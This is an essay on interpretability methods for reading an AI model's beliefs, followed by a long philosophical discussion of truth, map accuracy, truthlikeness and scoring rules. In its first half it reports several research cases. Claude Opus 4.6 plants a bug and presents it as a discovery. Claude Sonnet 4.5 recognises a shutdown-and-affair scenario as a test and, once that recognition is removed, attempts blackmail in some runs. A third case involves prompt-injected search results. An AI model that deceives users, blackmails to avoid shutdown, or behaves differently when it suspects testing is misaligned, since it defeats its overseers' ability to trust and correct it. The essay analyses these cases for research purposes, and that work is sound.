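Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" ranks high on the lens in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, the model answered 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. Swapping the hidden step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the effect doesn't come from the "spider" vector containing some of the answer "8", because then both swaps should work at the same depth.

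To test whether these vectors had a special role, the researchers also built representations of the hidden steps without using the lens, and split each into a part made of lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed 61% of answers as expected. Swapping the remainder changed 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers kept the hidden step's lens vectors at their original levels.

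Another experiment resembles the test for symbols in which Mary's pattern replaces John's. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. The pattern looks very much like a reusable part. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap gave the right result only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

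The model doesn't use these words for everything. Given a passage in Spanish and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Gabriel García Márquez. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", it named Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. Line lengths gave a similar result. While the model was only breaking lines, no numbers appeared on the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't change where the lines broke. When the model was asked for the length of a line, the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. So one model may have a count that it uses automatically and a more word-like version for reporting and reasoning. The operation claim may be closer to the truth for some tasks than for others, even within one network.

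The lens still doesn't find propositions. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Two of their cases show that the lens doesn't identify attitudes either. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 read invented search results, and the lens showed "fake" and "injection", apparently because the model had recognized an attempt to manipulate it. In the other, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery, and the lens again showed "fake". The word was part of a judgment about someone else's text in the first case and part of a plan in the second, but only the surrounding text distinguishes them.

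### The same belief from different circuits

Even a perfect log of propositions could miss important differences between networks. Suppose one network stores "Paris is in France" and infers "Paris is in France or Spain" when asked, while another stores both separately. Their logs would contain the same two entries. But if we edited each network to change "Paris is in France" to "Paris is in Italy", the first would stop saying that Paris is in France or Spain, while the second might continue to say it. We could predict this difference from the networks' circuits, but not from the logs alone.

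Othello networks may contain a real example. In 2024 a group that included Adam Karvonen reported that such a network tracks the board partly through many narrow rules, each covering a few particular squares. A network with one general rule for turning discs over could match it on every ordinary game and still differ on a strange position.

Chalmers's proposal to log only active attitudes doesn't solve the problem, because both networks have the same active judgment once someone asks about France or Spain. His proposals to log reasons and mechanisms do better, because those logs would show that one belief produced the other in the first network but not in the second. So the propositions alone aren't enough for prediction, and he accepts that an account of the algorithm will often predict a system's behavior better. He thinks attitudes are still useful because people can understand them and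 because they capture what different mechanisms have in common. For example, two coding agents with quite different circuits might both be trying to hide a mistake, and a diagram of each circuit wouldn't make that similarity obvious.

### Starting from behavior

Friedman and Duede would begin with what a system does. They borrow a comparison from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. People first noticed that birds fly by flapping their wings, and only then could they ask what feathers contribute. Friedman and Duede think researchers should likewise vary a model's training, standing instructions, prompts, tools and the conversation so far, and see how its behavior changes. They also recommend severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability being tested.

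One of their examples is a 2025 study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their opinions on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. The researchers found this without looking inside the models, and it is useful to know before relying on a model in a long conversation.

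Friedman and Duede also question what researchers can learn by studying a representation in isolation. A model writing a couplet may plan to end a line with "hat" while "cat" continues to influence the words before it. The philosopher Iwan Williams takes this as a sign that the plan lacks the commitment of a real intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people often choose a way of carrying out plan A that leaves plan B open. Researchers could test which description fits by changing the earlier line so that "hat" no longer works and seeing how the model adapts.

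Behavior is a poor guide, however, when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the role of an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared on the lens early in the scenario. When the researchers removed these and related words from the activations, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. More tests of the same kind might never have revealed this if the model had recognized each one as a test. Friedman and Duede accept that such strategic behavior is a problem for their approach.

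The removal may also have disturbed other judgments, since "false" and "sham" have uses besides spotting tests. The model still declined in the great majority of runs. The researchers could find the effect only by watching what the altered model did, so their experiment supports looking inside a model but doesn't show that this can replace studying its behavior.

### What each method would miss

The bug that Claude Opus 4.6 decided to plant is a useful case for comparing these methods. A reviewer who saw only a report of the bug would have no reason to suspect that the model had planted it. A reviewer who also saw the edit would know that it had, but not whether it was trying to deceive the user or just to complete the task.

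A truth probe might mark "this bug was in the original code" as false if someone thought to test that statement, but it wouldn't explain why the model was about to assert it. An autoencoder might have a feature for deception, but the feature could also be active when the model reads about deception. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan, and "fake" before any such word appeared in the model's own text. This would be a good reason to examine the session, but not enough to establish a goal. A sentence decoder might produce "I will add a bug and say that I found it", but the sentence might look just as convincing if the decoder had guessed it from the situation.

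An ideal thought log would include the judgment that there is no bug and perhaps the goal that the user should believe there is one. To justify listing that goal, researchers would need to know how the model behaves when circumstances change. If it stops planting bugs when told that an honest report of failure is acceptable, its goal was probably to complete the task. If it continues, and hides the edit more carefully when an inspection seems likely, deception is a better explanation.

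Chalmers warns that a sophisticated system could evade thought logging in many ways. A dishonest habit might also escape notice even if the system isn't trying to evade logging. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model might misbehave automatically after enough practice, much as Claude continued a passage in Spanish no matter which word the researchers substituted for "Spanish". The lens might then show nothing unusual, and a log of active attitudes might contain no intention to deceive, even though the model kept misleading people.

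## Whether truth is the right measure of good cognition

Philosophers usually judge a mind by whether many of its beliefs are true and few are false. But truth belongs to sentences and the propositions they express. Nobody would call a set of connection weights true, and people are more likely to call a street map accurate than true. So if a brain keeps most of its knowledge as maps in activation space, either truth applies to maps as well, or something else makes one brain's knowledge better than another's.

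### Doubts about truth as the aim

Paul Churchland raised the question in a 1982 essay, later reprinted as "The Ontological Status of Observables: In Praise of the Superempirical Virtues". He was answering Bas van Fraassen, who held that a good scientific theory only has to be right about what people can observe. Van Fraassen thought a theory's simplicity or unity could be a reason to use it, but not a reason to believe in the unobservable things it describes. Churchland calls such virtues superempirical because they go beyond agreement with observation, and he argues that nobody can do without them, even when forming beliefs about observable things. For example, everything you have seen is compatible with the coins in a closed drawer having vanished. You think they are still there because that fits a simpler and more unified picture of the world.

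In the same essay, Churchland doubted that truth is the main aim of cognition. Sea slugs and octopuses, like people, constantly adjust their neural connections, and these adjustments serve to control behavior. Few of the creatures that learn have sentences that could be true. He suggested that science might one day replace truth with a better aim. In *Plato's Camera*, that aim is a good fit between a map and its domain. A map of faces fits well if the distances between its points match the real similarities between faces.

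In *Epistemology in The Age of Neuroscience* (1987), Patricia Churchland argues that true belief isn't a goal of nervous systems and that truth "definitely takes the hindmost". Natural selection favors nervous systems that help animals feed, flee, fight and reproduce, which mostly means getting the body to the right place at the right time. A new way of representing the world will spread if it improves an animal's control of its body.

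Stich goes further in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) and asks why anyone should want true beliefs. Suppose each belief is a brain state, and some rule pairs it with the condition under which it is true. The rule that fits our intuitions pairs thoughts about water with H₂O. Another rule would pair them with H₂O or any other liquid that looks and behaves the same. A belief is true* if the condition assigned by the second rule is met. If a distant planet has only the look-alike liquid, the belief that it has no water is true but not true*. Endlessly many such rules are possible, and Stich thinks ours is special only because we inherited it. He doubts that many people would value truth for its own sake once they saw this.

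True beliefs are not always the most useful. In Stich's example, a man correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it, and dies when it crashes. If he had thought it left at 8:45, he would have missed it and lived. Stich concludes that we should judge ways of thinking by how well they lead to what the thinker values, and that different people may value different things.

These three positions are compatible, but they are about different things. Patricia Churchland's claim is about what shaped nervous systems and does not settle what people should want from them now. Stich's claim is about value and would apply even to a mind made entirely of sentences. Stich could not object to a badly distorted map that kept its owner safe and happy, but Paul Churchland would still call it a bad map.

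Paul Churchland can say this because he remains a scientific realist, someone who thinks science describes a world that doesn't depend on us, including its unobservable parts. Some philosophers argue that since nearly all past theories turned out false, ours probably will too. Churchland replies that past theories were partly correct maps and that scientists replaced them with better ones, so we should expect future maps to be better still.

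Critics doubt that Churchland is entitled to this. Kirschenmann (1996) argues that Churchland can only distinguish useful explanations from useless ones, not show that some are better as knowledge. Churchland had defended simplicity on the grounds that simple networks generalize better, which Kirschenmann finds hardly tenable. Later experience partly supports Kirschenmann, because very large networks often generalize better than small ones. *Beyond Eliminative Materialism* (2011) argues that if several maps can each be good for some purpose, Churchland can no longer call folk psychology false in any significant sense. He could still call it a poor map, but then he would need to show that another map serves the same purpose better. McCauley reads Churchland more sympathetically, as wanting to transform rather than abolish the study of how people ought to reason.

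### Two models of Mars

The best argument for Churchland's measure is that counting truths can rate two theories as equal when one is clearly better. Suppose two models predict where Mars will be each night along its path around the sky, in whole degrees. The first model is always 1 degree too far along and the second is always 10. Neither makes a true prediction, so they tie at zero, yet any astronomer would choose the first.

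Counting the positions each model rules out doesn't help. If Mars is at 100°, and the first model puts it at 101° and the second at 110°, each model gives an answer to 360 questions of the form "Is Mars at *x* degrees?" Each gets two wrong, the real position and the one it predicts, and the other 358 right, so they tie again.

One could instead count predictions that are roughly right. If a prediction within 5 degrees counts as right, the first model is right every night and the second never is. Both would always fail with a limit of half a degree and always succeed with a limit of 20 degrees. But no limit puts the second model ahead, so the choice of limit does little harm here.

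It matters more when errors vary. Compare the first model with a third, which is exactly right on nine nights out of ten and 8 degrees off on the other:

| Model | Exact predictions in ten nights | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 degree off | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 degrees off on one night | 9 | 0.8 | 6.4 |

The third model does best on exact predictions and average error, but not on squared error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily. Someone whose telescope shows a patch of sky 4 degrees wide would do better with the first model, because it always brings Mars into view, while someone who has to name the exact degree would do better with the third. So we can't judge how good a model is from the claim that it "fits" its domain unless we also know how much each kind of error matters.

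### Measuring distance from the truth

A defender of truth can reply that false theories may still be close to the truth. Karl Popper tried to define this closeness in 1963. On his definition, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences and no false consequences that B lacks, and A either has a true consequence that B lacks or avoids a false one that B has.

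In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory on this definition. Suppose a false theory A has a true consequence *t* that B lacks. If *f* is any false consequence of A, then "*f* and *t*" is false and follows from A, but it doesn't follow from B, because B doesn't imply *t*. So A also has a false consequence that B lacks. For example, "Mars is at 101°" implies the truth that Mars is within 5 degrees of 100°, which "Mars is at 110°" doesn't, but it also implies the falsehood that Mars is at 101°.

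A could instead be better by avoiding one of B's false consequences, *g*. A and B share some other false consequence, *f*. The statement "Either *f* is false or *g* is true" is true because *f* is false, and it follows from B because *g* does. It can't follow from A, since A implies *f* and would then imply *g* as well. A therefore lacks one of B's true consequences. So A can't do better than B on either true or false consequences without doing worse on the other.

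Later theories start from distances between possible states of the world. In a standard example, the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Someone who says it is cold, rainy and windy makes one mistake, while someone who says it is cold, dry and still makes three. The first person therefore seems closer to the truth.

Miller objected that this depends on the choice of words. Call weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Anything we can say with "hot", "rainy" and "windy" we can also say with "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan". The real weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, but the mistakes come out differently:

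| Claim | Mistakes about hot, rainy, windy | Mistakes about hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | 1 |

The usual reply is that being rainy is a more natural property than being Minnesotan. That seems right, but both vocabularies describe the same weather equally well, so the truth of the statements can't show which property is more natural. A theory of closeness to the truth needs some account of which similarities are real, and Churchland's maps give one by putting similar things near each other. But he can't simply use the brain's own distances, because we want to know whether those distances are right. He has to say that the better map is the one whose distances lead to better predictions over a wide range of cases.

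### Scoring degrees of belief

Another reply starts from the fact that people hold beliefs with more or less confidence. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.8 hasn't said anything that rain or sunshine would make strictly false, but she has done better if it rains. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 means that it didn't. If it rains, her score is

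(1 − 0.8)² = 0.04

and if it stays dry, it is (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better.

Squaring the difference between a forecaster's reported probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) gives her a reason to report what she thinks. Suppose she is 70% confident of rain, and lower scores are better. If she reports 0.7, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she claims to be certain, she can expect 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. With the plain difference, she would expect 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for claiming to be certain, so she would do better by overstating her confidence.

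The philosopher James Joyce used scores of this kind in 1998 to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone gives 0.6 both to rain and to no rain. Whether or not it rains, her two scores add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If she had given 0.5 to each, they would have added up to 0.50, so she could have been sure of being more accurate without knowing anything about the weather. The goal of accuracy therefore constrains belief without any appeal to usefulness. It also supports conditionalization, the standard rule for revising probabilities, because someone who plans to follow it expects to score better than with any other plan.

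The Brier score doesn't automatically rank the two models of Mars. If each gives a probability of 1 to its predicted degree and 0 to the rest, each scores 1 on two of the 360 questions and 0 on the others, for a total of 2. The totals differ if we instead ask, "Is Mars at *x* degrees or further along?" With Mars at 100°, the first model is wrong only about 101 and totals 1, while the second is wrong about every number from 101 to 110 and totals 10. Meteorologists use a ranked version of the Brier score that works this way.

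A defender of propositions can explain that the first model is better because it gets more of the second set of questions right, and both sets are about true and false statements. But the second set works because its questions follow the order of positions in the sky. The scoring rule doesn't supply that order, just as the theories of distance from the truth couldn't explain why "rainy" was a better word than "Minnesotan".

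### What true beliefs are good for

Alvin Goldman, the best-known defender of truth as the goal of inquiry, held that we should judge methods and institutions by how far they lead people to true beliefs on questions that interest them. In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), he scores a true belief 1, no opinion 0.5, and a false belief 0. If the question is whether Mars is at 101°, someone who trusts the better model scores 0, less than someone with no opinion. If the question is whether Mars will be visible through the telescope tonight, she scores 1. Goldman's measure therefore depends on people asking suitable questions. This is less of a weakness than it sounds, because people rarely want to know things with arbitrary precision.

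His answer to Stich is that true beliefs normally help people get what they want, because people who act on correct beliefs about how to achieve their goals tend to achieve them. The man who caught the flight also wanted to stay alive, and he would have survived if he had known the plane would crash. Stich can reply that nobody knows everything relevant, and that learning one truth while ignorant of others can make things worse. But the example doesn't give anyone a better policy than seeking true beliefs, since a person who set out to believe that flights leave an hour late would usually miss them.

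In 1993, Hilary Kornblith pointed out a further problem for Stich's pragmatism. Someone who chooses between ways of thinking by their consequences has to work out correctly what those consequences are. If she used beliefs that were merely true*, she might choose a way of thinking that only seemed to serve her goals. People therefore have a reason to care about accuracy, whatever else they value. This doesn't show that truth has value for its own sake. It also doesn't require the accurate states to be sentences, since a rat comparing two routes needs an accurate map.

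### Whether map accuracy is truth under another name

Churchland's critics can use the same point against him, because if a map is accurate when things are arranged as it shows, its accuracy looks very much like truth. For example, a map with three towns 3, 4 and 5 centimeters apart, at 10 kilometers to the centimeter, is accurate if the towns are 30, 40 and 50 kilometers apart. A proposition understood as a set of possible worlds captures that condition exactly. On this reading, Churchland has given up sentences but kept the idea that thoughts should correspond to the world.

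I think the charge is largely correct, and that Churchland can accept most of it. A realist who says that one map is better than another must mean that it is more like what it maps. If Churchland said only that the better map guides behavior better, his view would no longer differ from Stich's. He objected to truth as a property of sentences, and a map can correspond to its domain without containing sentences.

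Truth, as most logicians understand it, doesn't come in degrees, but the accuracy of a map does. Every real map is somewhat wrong, and some are less wrong than others. It may also be harder to say what the distances should match in a map of similarities than in a map of towns. Two faces can be alike in shape and different in coloring, and nothing about the faces determines how much shape and coloring should each count. If that depends on what the brain uses the map for, then the standard of accuracy for a similarity map is partly practical. If nature itself contains the right groupings, as Churchland believes in the case of science, then the standard can be as objective as it is for a map of towns.

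### Useful falsehoods

In *True Enough* (2017), Catherine Elgin argues that good cognition can include claims that everyone knows are false, which she calls felicitous falsehoods. The ideal gas law, for example, treats a gas as molecules that take up no space and don't attract one another. No such gas exists, but the law predicts the volume of a given amount of carbon dioxide at ordinary pressure and 0°C to within about 1%, and it helps people understand why a sealed can bursts in a fire. The law fails badly at very high pressures, where the size of the molecules matters.

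For Elgin, a claim is true enough if its departure from the truth makes no difference to the purpose at hand. A falsehood can also make clear what a more accurate description might obscure. The ideal gas model isolates the features that real gases share, which a complete account of each gas would bury in detail. She therefore thinks that understanding is a better aim than a stock of true beliefs. Understanding belongs to an account of a subject, which as a whole must fit the facts even if some of its parts are false. Scientists accept the false parts, meaning that they use them in reasoning and action, without believing them.

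Defenders of truth can reasonably reply that a chemist who uses the gas law has a true belief, namely that real gases behave roughly as the law says at low pressures. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa argued in 2019 that idealizations are only convenient, and that understanding comes from the truths idealizations help people find. This explains why the chemist isn't confused, but it explains less well why she should prefer the simple law for teaching or thinking when she has a more accurate equation on her computer. To explain that, we have to count something besides the number of truths, and Churchland's simplicity and unity are obvious candidates.

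### Judging whole models

Richard Ngo (2024), in *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, similarly argues against treating ideal reasoning as assigning probabilities to propositions that are simply true or false. He first objects that many statements are true only to a degree or in a certain sense. If someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, answering yes is misleading if the only water is in the cells of an eggplant.

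His second complaint is that people mostly reason with models, such as a sense of a friend's personality or of how liquids flow, and can put only part of them into words. Even when we can state a model, he thinks we should judge it as a whole. A mostly true statement can imply one that seems much less true. For example, it is mostly true that the Earth is a sphere, and exactly true that a sphere has the same radius in every direction. Together these imply that every point on the Earth's surface, mountains included, is the same distance from its center, which he says seems ridiculous. Ngo would separate the claim "in the spherical model, all points are equally far from the center" from the question of how close the model is to the real Earth.

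This example is weaker than it looks. Every point on the Earth's surface, including the sea floor, is within about 20 kilometers of an average radius of 6,371 kilometers, or about a third of 1%. If "the Earth is a sphere" means that it is a sphere to within a third of 1%, then it follows that every point is equally far from the center to within a third of 1%, which is true. The conclusion seems ridiculous only because we read it more strictly than the premise. But whoever reasons this way has to keep track of the margin of error through every step, and thinking of the model as a whole is one way to do so.

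John Wentworth replied to Ngo that these statements are ambiguous, so we should work out what the speaker meant and reason about that. Ngo answered that sometimes there is nothing to work out. If a friend says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years, he may never have considered whether people who had become a different species would count. Another reader of *Why I'm not a Bayesian* objected that any formal model can be broken down into propositions, such as its equations. That is true of what the model states, but it doesn't tell us how to grade the model. Both models of Mars consist of propositions, and we saw that counting the true ones didn't rank them.

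Ngo admits that he has no definition of degrees of truth. Popper's definition failed, and none since has won wide acceptance. Machine learning researchers do grade whole models by their loss, a number that measures their errors on a set of examples. But the loss depends heavily on the examples chosen. The model of Mars that fails one night in ten would look perfect on a test that left out those nights.

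Ngo would reserve Bayesian reasoning for the special case where we already have all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is exactly true. This applies to finding out a stranger's name, but not to building a theory that unites gravity with quantum physics. Scoring rules require a little less, since they can also rank forecasters who are all somewhat wrong, but someone must still have thought of the possibilities first.

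### Whether fitness beats truth

Patricia Churchland's claim about evolution is the easiest of these to test, at least in a mathematical model. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, has defended a much stronger version of it. In *The interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash compare what we see to the icons on a computer screen, which help people use the machine because they hide what is happening inside it. Their early evidence came from simulations. In *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?*, Hoffman, Singh and Mark describe evolutionary games in which strategies tuned to fitness drove accurate perception to extinction.

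Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, then gave a mathematical proof. They assume the world can be in various states, each with some value for an animal's survival and reproduction. The animal's senses turn these states into a smaller number of signals, and it has to choose between the things that cause them. Two strategies compete. An animal using "Truth" works out the most probable state behind each signal and picks the signal whose most probable state has the higher value. An animal using "Fitness-only" works out the average value of each signal, weighting each state by its probability, and picks the signal with the higher average.

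In their example there are three foods and two signals. The chance of each food, given each signal, follows from how common the food is and how often it causes that signal:

| Food | Fitness value | Chance given signal 1 | Chance given signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 20 | 1/13 | 3/15 |
| Fairly good | 4 | 9/13 | 3/15 |
| Slightly worse | 3 | 3/13 | 9/15 |

The most probable food is the fairly good one for signal 1 and the slightly worse one for signal 2, so Truth picks signal 1. But the average values are

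signal 1: (1 × 20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3)/13 = 5

signal 2: (3 × 20 + 3 × 4 + 9 × 3)/15 = 6.6

Fitness-only therefore picks signal 2 and does better, because signal 2 is more likely to mean the excellent food.

According to the theorem, if the fitness values and the frequencies of states are picked at random, Fitness-only will strictly dominate Truth with a probability of at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of signals. This bound is one third for four signals and 98% for 101. A strategy that maximizes average fitness can't have a lower average than one that doesn't, so that part of the theorem is secure. The stated probability is less secure, because the proof treats the two strategies' favorite signals as unrelated even though both strategies depend on the same fitness values. If similar states usually have similar values, the strategies should agree more often than the proof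 assumes.

The result also depends on a peculiar idea of truth. After signal 2, the Truth strategy acts as if the slightly worse food were certain, although it has a 40% chance of being wrong. Fitness-only uses all three probabilities, and it does better on the Brier score summed over the three foods, where lower is better. Certainty about the slightly worse food has an expected score of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, while the probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 have an expected score of 0.56. The winning strategy in this example therefore uses a more accurate picture of the world, and it wins because it also takes the stakes into account. Hoffman's defenders can answer that an animal doesn't need to represent the probabilities, since selection could build in the two averages, 5 and 6.6, directly.

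Cohen's *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception* (2015) argues that Hoffman's case rests on misunderstandings introduced early in the argument. Whether an animal's perceptions are accurate seems to depend on what they are about. If a signal means "good to eat" and the food is good to eat, the signal seems accurate. In Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), Hoffman answers that perceptions don't accurately represent fitness either and are just good enough to beat the competition. A reader there objects that perceptions aren't propositions, so they can't be true or false.

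Averages like 5 and 6.6 work only while the animal's needs stay the same. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, give the example of a frog whose eggs need moderately salty water. If the frog only had to lay eggs, it could see very fresh and very salty pools as the same "bad" color. But if the best food lives in fresh water, a hungry frog has to tell those pools apart. If its perception can't change with its goals, it has to see the pools in a way that works for both laying eggs and finding food.

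Berke and colleagues tested this with simulated animals that saw 11 amounts of a resource in two colors. They counted perception as veridical if it kept the order of the amounts, for example by showing 1 to 5 as red and 6 to 11 as green. This is a low standard, but it suits maps better than sentences. With a single task, only 8% of the simulations ended with veridical perception, much as Hoffman had found. The share was 12% with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. Adding a few tasks made little difference in this setup. The result also assumes that goals don't change how things look, which psychologists still dispute.

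Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a general version of Hoffman's result, which is the special case of a single task. An animal loses nothing by merging two states into one perception if they have the same value for every task. Otherwise, the loss grows with the average squared difference between their values. Suppose that fresh and very salty pools are both worth 0 to a frog for laying eggs, but are worth 10 and 0 for finding food. If the frog only lays eggs, the average squared difference is 0. If it does both equally often, the average is (0² + 10²)/2 = 50, so selection favors telling the pools apart. Dalla Riva also recounts an earlier objection that animals need to keep things like salt or temperature in balance, and an animal that perceives only "bad" can't tell whether it needs more or less.

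Some inaccuracy may be useful. A comment on Leiter Reports (2019) recalls Christopher Peacocke's example of an animal that sees a predator as 20 feet away when it is 30 feet away, and survives because it flees sooner. An animal that saw the distance correctly and fled at 30 feet would do just as well, and it would also be better at judging whether it could jump a ditch. The error is an advantage only if the animal is limited in how it can use what it sees.

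So Patricia Churchland's premise doesn't imply that truth comes last. Selection acts on behavior, but an animal that uses one map for many purposes needs that map to be accurate about the differences that matter for those purposes. This requirement is closer to Paul Churchland's standard than to a count of true beliefs. But selection doesn't favor accuracy about differences that never affected our ancestors' survival. Time runs slightly faster on a mountain than in the valley below, for example, but no animal needed to perceive this, and people established it only with theory and very accurate clocks.
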